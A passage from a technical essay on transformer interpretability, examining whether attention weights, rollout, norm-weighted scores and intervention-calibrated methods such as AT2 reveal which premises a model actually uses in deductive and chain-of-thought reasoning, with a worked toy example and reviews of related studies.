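A person reading the weights could still find the gold proof by following them from the question to the rule and then to the fact. Norm weighting selects the rule, and the rule's row in layer 1 gives 0.6 to the fact, twice what it gives to the start token. Raw attention would instead lead the reader first to "Bob is tall", whose row gives most of its weight to the start token.

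We can turn this reading into a score by multiplying layer 2's norm-weighted scores by layer 1's rollout links. R then gets 0.255, F gets 0.173 and D gets 0.058, which identifies the right set of premises.

The other repair is to change how much rollout attributes to the residual stream. If attention supplies a share λ of every vector, instead of one half, the scores become

$$F: \lambda(0.15 - 0.02\lambda), \qquad R: \lambda(0.25 - 0.205\lambda), \qquad D: \lambda(0.35 - 0.32\lambda)$$

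D falls below both premises once λ exceeds about 0.87. With λ = 1, which ignores the residual stream, the scores are 0.13 for F, 0.045 for R and 0.03 for D. That ranking is a bad reason to prefer λ = 1, because other positions supply only about 19% of a vector in BERT-base, as measured by the mixing ratio, and with a share that low, rollout again ranks the distractor first. A high λ ranks D last by treating Bob's position as if it kept hardly anything about Bob after layer 1, which is wrong. With enough settings to choose from, a researcher who knows the gold proof can usually find one that reproduces that proof.

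### The same weights with a different premise in use

No formula that takes only attention weights as input can solve the problem, because the same weights can go with different norm-weighted scores. If every weight in the example stays the same but the rule's and the distractor's transformed values swap lengths, so that R has 0.4 and D has 3, the norm-weighted scores become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for D and 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 for R.

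A model can have these lengths together with the old weights because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, separate matrices determine the two. Changing the value matrix in layer 2 can't affect the weights in layers 1 or 2, and the model has no later attention layer whose weights it could indirectly affect.

Now suppose that the distractor's vector points along *u* if Bob is tall and the opposite way if Bob is short, while the rule's vector depends on Anne as before. If Bob is tall and Anne is kind, the preference for "yes" is 0.75 + 0.06 = 0.81. If Bob is short instead, it falls to −0.69 and the model answers "no", so the answer to a question about Anne now depends on Bob's height. If only Anne changes, from kind to rude, the preference falls to 0.69 and the model still answers "yes". The probability of "yes" drops from 69% to 67%, and even that effect would vanish if the rule's vector were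 at right angles to *u*.

Raw attention, rollout, flow and the best single route give this model exactly the same scores as the original one. Three of the four rank Bob's sentence first, which is wrong for the original model and right for this one. Any other method that uses only the weights would also score the two models identically, so no such method could rank the premises correctly for both.

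The argument extends to any number of layers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, point out that if one keeps the query and key matrices of every layer and sets the final output matrix to zero, the attention patterns look as meaningful as before even though the output is the same for every input. They call the proof trivial, and a constant output is an extreme case, but the same idea applies to models that respond to their input.

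Let *z* be the final vector at the answer position, after any normalisation, and let *u* be any readout direction, so that the model's preference for "yes" is *u* · *z*. Changing the fact moves *z* by $\Delta_F$, and changing the distractor moves it by $\Delta_D$. As long as these two vectors aren't zero and don't lie along the same line, we can choose two readouts such that

$$u_1 \cdot \Delta_F \neq 0,\quad u_1 \cdot \Delta_D = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 \cdot \Delta_F = 0,\quad u_2 \cdot \Delta_D \neq 0$$

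A model with the first readout uses the fact and ignores this change to the distractor, and a model with the second does the reverse. Since the readout comes after all the attention layers, the two models have identical attention weights in every head, on every prompt. The argument fails only if changing one of the premises leaves *z* unchanged, or if both changes shift *z* along the same line.

The attention weights here don't determine which premises the model uses. Brunner and colleagues proved the converse for long texts, where a head's output doesn't determine its weights.

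### Lengths and directions

Norm weighting distinguishes the original model from the one with swapped lengths, but vector lengths aren't enough to show which premises a model uses. If the original lengths are restored and the rule's vector points in a direction that neither the last feed-forward network nor the readout responds to, the norm-weighted score of R is still 0.45. Changing the rule or the fact, however, no longer affects the answer. The repaired score, which multiplied norms by the links of layer 1, still ranks R and F above D, although the model now uses none of the three.

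Reversing the rule's vector gives another model with the same weights and lengths, but this one answers "no" because Anne is kind. Lopardo and colleagues show how the missing sign affects an explanation. They applied several methods to one prediction of a sentiment model. All of the methods gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only two showed that it counted towards a negative verdict. The attention scores did not, and they also ranked "popular" as the most important word, which none of the other methods did.

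*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) reports that its direction-based method, ALTI, outperformed gradient-based methods in tests that removed words from the input of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. But ALTI could also give the unread rule a high score, because it compares each vector only with the output of its own layer.

A direction that no later component reads is an idealisation, at least before the last layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) looked for such directions after layer 8 of a trained model and found none, not even one that was unread by just the query matrices of the later heads. But three layers of heads came after that point, whereas the rule's vector in the example is added in the last attention layer, with only the feed-forward network and the readout after it. A weak response from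 these two parts would also be enough for the example, since the vector's effect would then be small, if not zero.

Trained models do write to directions that they read weakly. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studied three Llama models and Qwen3-1.7B. In each model, between five and ten coordinates of the residual stream reach very large values. Attention and feed-forward layers keep adding to these coordinates, but most of the matrices that read the stream respond to them less than to nearly all others. The paper calls this "read-blindness", which is somewhat too strong. In Qwen3-1.7B, the paper's score for the value matrices implies that the squared response to a typical one of these coordinates is about a third of the average, even in the layer that responds least.

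A vector with little direct effect on the output can still be useful. According to *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), an early feed-forward layer adds a long vector at the first token that lies almost entirely in directions to which the final output matrix gives little weight. The attention sink depends on signals in those directions, so later heads must respond to them.

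### From invented models to trained ones

The Anne example proves that these disagreements are possible, but not how often they occur. Its weights were chosen to produce them, and other weights would have made all five scores agree with the gold proof. Training adjusts queries, keys, values and readout together, so a trained model might give most of its attention to the premises it uses even though the architecture doesn't require it.

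Wen and colleagues provide a case in which it does not. They trained small transformers to continue sequences of nested brackets, where the next closing bracket must match the last one still open. Models forced to attend equally to every available token still reached over 99% accuracy. After "[" the deciding bracket is the first token, and after "( ) [" it is the third, but the weights are uniform in both cases, so the model must select the bracket through the vectors. They also prove, for a class of two-layer models, that perfect prediction at every length requires the contributions of a matched pair to cancel. Each bracket in the pair can therefore have a large norm-weighted score even though the two have no effect together.

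They also found structured attention patterns that were uninformative. A one-layer model they trained to copy its input seemed to attend only to closing brackets, but it copied over 90% of the input correctly. Copying doesn't require attention, because the residual stream already holds each position's own token.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a mismatch in a model that was neither artificially restricted to uniform attention nor trained on an unusually easy task like copying. The model, a two-layer encoder, learned to predict whether an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1, using a list of 128 numbers calculated from the curve, and was right about 99% of the time. Konda applied activation patching to pairs of curves with different ranks and measured how much of the difference in output each position's vector restored.

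The 31st number had the largest effect, 3.4%, but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head that Konda compares with these effects. Of the numbers listed, the 11th received the most attention, 0.101, but had an effect of less than 1%. Duplication may explain part of this contrast. Ten later numbers in the list depend on the 11th and only three on the 31st, so the model can recover more of the information lost when the 11th is changed. But duplication can't explain all of it, because eight later numbers depend on the 13th, which had both high attention (0.095) and the second-largest effect (3.1%). Attention did indicate the right kind of input, since nearly all the heads in the first layer favoured the prime-numbered positions, which determine the rest of the list, although it was a poor guide to which of those positions mattered most.

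## How attention scores compare with the effect of changing the input

Konda's comparison covered a single head in a small model of elliptic curves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' work is more useful for language models because they tested attention against removal experiments, then used such experiments to correct the attention scores. In earlier work, they had found that attention averaged over all heads identified the text a model relied on almost as well as removal experiments did for some models, but was very inaccurate for others. Their correction method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head.

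### One coefficient per head

AT2 scores "sources", which can be tokens, sentences or whole passages. Let $a_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head *h* of layer *l* gives to source *s* while the model generates its response, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Averaged attention is the special case in which all the coefficients θ are equal. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 coefficients.

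To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model on each with 32 random removals. Each removal gave every token a one-half chance of being hidden from attention in all layers and heads. They recorded the probability the model gave to its original response, then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the log-odds of that probability. This takes 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

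They evaluated the scores with two measures, on 400 new examples from each dataset. The top-5 drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. For the linear datamodeling score, which covers all the sources, they removed many random sets of sources and predicted the effect of each removal from the total score of the sources that remained. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the response's actual probabilities.

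AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on both measures when Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions about documents. It also roughly matched a method that needs much more computation, which fits a separate linear model to the effects of many removals for every response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The results were similar for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B when the sources included the model's own written reasoning. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

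Averaging attention over all heads can hide a head that attends to the relevant text. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a kicker had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the match report, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. The average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

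Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires two passages and most of the others are distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with a linear model fitted to 32 removals per question did. For a proof tree, this evidence is encouraging but indirect, because if a model wrongly relied on a distractor, a faithful score would keep that distractor and pruning wouldn't help. Better answers show that the high-scoring passages support the correct answer, but not that the model used those passages the first time.

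### Why the coefficients need interventions

The two-layer example about Anne shows why nobody could have chosen AT2's coefficients from attention weights alone. The attention weights from the question to the fact, the rule and the distractor are all 0.1 in layer 1, and are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 respectively in layer 2. With a coefficient of 1 for layer 1 and −0.2 for layer 2, the scores are 0.09 for the fact, 0.07 for the rule and 0.05 for the distractor. These scores rank both premises that the original model uses above the one it ignores.

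The model with swapped vector lengths has the same attention weights but relies mainly on the distractor. It needs a coefficient of +0.2 for layer 2, which gives the distractor 0.15, the rule 0.13 and the fact 0.11. We can't tell from the attention weights which sign is right, but a removal experiment would show us. The coefficients also don't necessarily describe the mechanism. In the original model, for example, the head with the negative coefficient delivers the rule.

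*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests that trained models differ in a similar way. The study removed the same text from the prompts of different models answering yes/no questions about a passage. The sizes of the resulting changes in the residual stream were closely related across models (r² = 0.86), but how far those changes pointed towards one answer or the other was not closely related (r² = 0.20). When the study removed single words instead of sentences, its measure of agreement on removal effects fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement on mean attention and rollout hardly changed. Two models can therefore have similar attention but depend on different words.

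One coefficient per head is also a crude correction, because it stays the same whether the vector at the attended position favours "yes" or "no" in a particular prompt. AT2 uses only the attention from the positions that generate the response, so it can miss a premise whose influence reaches the response through other tokens, like the rule in the *A Implies B* circuit, unless some direct attention weight happens to rise and fall with that influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, it probably attends to the evidence for both, even though it writes only one.

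*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, but it learns its coefficients using attention features only from runs that ended in a correct answer. These coefficients may not work for wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful.

Calibration isn't always necessary. RIFT predicted the effects of replacing tokens fairly well without any learned coefficients, but mostly on prompts where the model had to copy something in a single jump.

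### A comparison that always starts with the distractor

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report very poor results for rollout. In one test, they joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text, followed by a question that only the science text answers. They subtracted each method's score for the story from its score for the science text. Rollout's results ranged from −0.39 to −0.52 across four decoders, so it scored the story higher than the science text.

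However, the story always came first, and rollout favours early tokens in decoders whatever they contain, so the test can't separate this bias from a failure to detect relevance. The results also contain an error somewhere. The scores for each text add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, but HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10.

Pramanik and colleagues also perturbed the input according to each method's scores and measured how far the output shifted. Rollout often ranked near the bottom, although on one of the two measures it ranked second to HETA for GPT-J and Phi-3 when they were continuing a biography. For Llama-3.1-70B, rollout has the same score, −1.48, on three quite different datasets, which makes those figures hard to trust.

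HETA itself uses attention. It multiplies a version of rollout, weighted by the lengths of the value vectors, by the sum of two other terms. One measures the curvature of the output's log-probability, and the other is the change in the output when the token is masked. HETA therefore includes a form of the test used to evaluate it. Pramanik and colleagues report that replacing the attention factor with equal weights lowers all the scores, which would mean that attention adds something to masking. This is only weak evidence, given the problems with the figures.

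*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also ranks its own method above rollout, mean attention and last-layer attention in removal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither comparison includes a method that learns coefficients for the attention weights, as AT2 does, so the results are evidence only against simple ways of combining the weights.

### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a sentence in such a chain can serve as a premise for later ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each. The model had written them for ten mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time.

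In their replacement test, the model continues the chain 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compare the two distributions of final answers, counting only continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. The text stays natural because the model writes the replacement itself. The test requires about 14,400 continuations for a chain of average length.

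To see whether attention picks out the same sentences, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence receives, in each head, from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, and the researchers call these receiver heads. The 16 most concentrated heads largely attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. They attend most to sentences that state a plan or express doubt, and little to calculations.

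The rank correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues say that a sentence's place in the chain affects its receiver-head score, so part of even this correlation may come from position.

They then blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. These masking scores correlated with the resampling results at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains.

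Some of the disagreement is expected, because masking and resampling measure different effects. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first leads toward 20, then switches in sentence 13 to converting the number to decimal, and eventually reaches the right answer, 19. Resampling shows that sentence 13 greatly improved the chances of a correct answer.

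Sentence 32 states the decimal value, 419,430. Resampling tends to give a calculation like this a low score, because the model usually repeats it if the sentence is missing. Masking hides the value from later sentences that the model has already written, and it linked sentence 32 to two sentences that check the conversion. We would want that link in a proof tree, even if the model could have recovered without the sentence.

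Receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads, but the difference appeared only when over a quarter of the model's heads were removed. With all its heads, the model solved 64.1% of a new set of problems. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads did not significantly change accuracy, whether they were receiver heads or randomly chosen heads from the same layers. With 512 heads removed, accuracy fell to 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the randomly chosen heads.

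### The nearest steps

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues tested the masking scores differently in *ReasoningFlow* (2026). They divided chains of reasoning into steps and drew an edge from each step to the later ones that build on it, labelling the edges with terms such as "infer" or "verify". Four people annotated 31 chains, and language models annotated 1,260 more. The researchers then measured how well masking scores predicted these edges in chains that QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B generated for competition mathematics and science questions.

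The scores did better than chance, but in all four combinations of model and task, they did not do significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. If the annotations are right, masking gives us little information about the structure of the argument beyond the distance between its steps.

The annotations have weaknesses that favour the simple rule. The prompt for the annotating model states that source steps are usually close to the step they support, so the model may have missed distant links. On the hand-annotated chains, its edges had an F1 of only 0.646. Lee and colleagues therefore inspected 30 step pairs with some of the highest masking scores but no annotated edge. Of these, 23.3% were annotation errors, and the rest were unconnected or connected only through other steps.

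Annotation errors thus explain some of the mismatch but probably not most of it. The sample contained only pairs where masking suggested a link that the annotation lacked, so it doesn't show how many annotated links masking missed. An indirect connection also isn't clearly a failure of the masking score, because blocking attention to an early step can change a much later one even if a reader would connect them through a third step.

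The larger problem is that the annotated graph records how the argument reads, which may differ from how the model produced it. Gold proofs have the same limitation, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies here too. For example, a step may seem to follow from an equation when the model copied the result from a later restatement.

The masking scores aren't a reliable alternative, though. Each is an average over all the words of a step, and many of those words depend more on the style of the preceding sentence than on any premise. That alone would favour nearby steps. The scores also agreed only weakly with resampling, in a comparison that involved no annotation. A more specific test would be to change a number in one step, keep the text in between, and check whether the number in the later step changes accordingly. I expect this would be fairer to both sides.

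### Rebuilding a search by perturbing attention

Attention weights are more informative when researchers alter them individually and then find out why each one matters. Saparov and colleagues did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), using small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. The prompt lists edges, a start and a goal, and the model has to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. This is equivalent to a simple kind of proof search, because if every edge is a rule such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", the path is a proof. The researchers designed the training problems so that shortcuts wouldn't work.

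Their procedure rebuilds the computation for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and its answer.
2. In the last layer, change each weight from the final token, first to zero and then to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the answer's score by more than a threshold, mark the weight as important.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, where a weight also counts as important if changing it alters an important weight in the last layer.
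4. For each important weight, replace one point's name in the prompt, or blank out one position, and recompute the query and the key. If their product changes enough, the weight depends on that piece of the input.
5. Work upwards from the first layer, tracking which pieces of the input each vector must contain for the important weights to make sense. Discard any weight without a route to the answer.

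Step 2 includes raising the weights because, in some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from that one token. This is possible because a missing token can be identified from a sum that lacks its vector. Any method that ranks tokens by attention would put the informative token last.

The reconstructions revealed what the paper calls a path-merging algorithm. Each point's position stores a set of points reachable from that point. If point 1's set contains point 3, and point 3's set contains point 5, a layer can merge the two sets, which adds point 5 to point 1's set. The model merges sets for all points in parallel, and the sets can double in size at each layer.

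Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 prompts and found that the algorithm explained almost all of them in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. They note that a model might also use other methods on some prompts.

The model can combine two rules before it connects either to a fact, as was possible in the problem about Erin, so a proof tree with one level per layer would misdescribe this computation. The procedure can reveal such an order because, unlike Hou and colleagues' classifier, it doesn't need a gold proof to produce its reconstruction.

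Changing every attention weight takes far too much computation for a large model. With six layers and 128 tokens, there are about 82,000 weights to change for a single prompt. These models also had only one head per layer and no causal mask.

### Choosing routes and heads to remove

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, try to find the important routes from a single run and use interventions only to check them. They score each link by its attention weight times the length of the value vector, leaving out the attention sink at the first token. Starting from the answer position, they keep the 15 strongest incoming links, then do the same at the positions those links come from, for up to four steps. To check the result, they set the selected weights to zero, rescale the others, and compare the damage with that from random sets of links of the same size.

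The two tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and choosing the right name to complete a sentence, don't require deduction. The table gives the average fall in the task score over 100 prompts.

| Task | Model | Selected links removed | Random links removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | GPT-2 Small | 4.42 | 0.09 |
| Repeated sequence | GPT-2 Medium | 1.51 | 0.00 |
| Repeated sequence | Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 |
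| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Small | 5.30 | 0.13 |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Medium | 3.06 | 0.01 |
| Choosing a name | Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 |

The differences are large, but random links are a weak control. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that the selected links carry far more attention than random ones, so removing them disturbs the model more regardless of where they end. They did not measure how much of the difference this explains. Most random links also end at positions that have little to do with the answer. A fairer control would remove other links that have similar weights and end at the same positions as the selected ones.

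Even then, the test would show only that the set of links matters as a whole. Multiplying the attention weights by the length of the value vectors helped only slightly, and raw attention would have supported the same main result.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, select heads by their causal effects instead. They gave four models deduction problems with worked examples, then changed one fact or rule so that the next reasoning step should change. Activation patching at the altered premise shows whether a head reads that premise, and patching just before the model outputs its choice shows whether the head contributes to that choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head accounted for over 30 percentage points of the probability of choosing the right rule.

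When they removed about 3% of the heads, chosen in this way, the share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero in all four models. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, removed 7% of the heads, chosen by their attention patterns, and found no significant effect. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a distinctive attention pattern is a poor way to find the heads on which an inference depends.

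Removing all the deduction heads also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge more than removing random heads did, so some of the collapse may reflect general damage. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the deduction heads attend mostly to the premise that the model goes on to select. We would need to know this to read a proof tree from the heads' attention weights.

### When the test misses a premise

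When attention scores and a removal test disagree, the removal test may be wrong. Suppose a prompt contains two separate proofs that Anne is calm, one from her being kind and another from her being patient. A model may use both proofs but still answer "yes" when either one is removed. Removing one premise at a time would then wrongly suggest that the model used none of them.

Removing many random premises at once, as AT2 does, avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose that only two premises matter, that the model always answers "yes" when the remaining premises allow it, and that each premise has a 50% chance of staying in the prompt. The table compares a case where the answer needs both premises with one where either is enough.

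| | Both premises needed | Either premise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" with the first premise present | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of "yes" with the first premise absent | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score of the first premise in a linear model | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing only the first premise | 1 | 0 |

The two cases in the table have different proof trees but identical linear scores. They illustrate a limitation that Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that AT2 doesn't capture interactions between tokens. Telling the cases apart requires removing the premises both singly and together. With 24 statements, there are 276 pairs to test. A calibrated attention score could reduce that number by suggesting a few candidates, since five statements make only ten pairs.

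Backup heads, which take over when researchers remove another head, cause a similar problem inside the network. They may be one reason removing 128 receiver heads made so little difference. Changing the premise itself is less vulnerable to this problem because every head that reads the premise receives the changed version.

Interventions can also put a model in a state that it never encountered in training. Kadem and Zheng list this among the main weaknesses of removing heads, along with the possibility that one head serves several functions. Hiding half the tokens of a prompt, or blocking attention to a sentence that the rest of the text refers to, can also create such a state. A drop in the answer's probability may then result from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of a premise.

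Changing "Anne is kind" to "Anne is rude" avoids most of this, because the prompt remains ordinary English and only the relevant fact differs. But it tests only that change. A model that responds to "rude" might not respond to "tall", even though the rule doesn't apply in either case.
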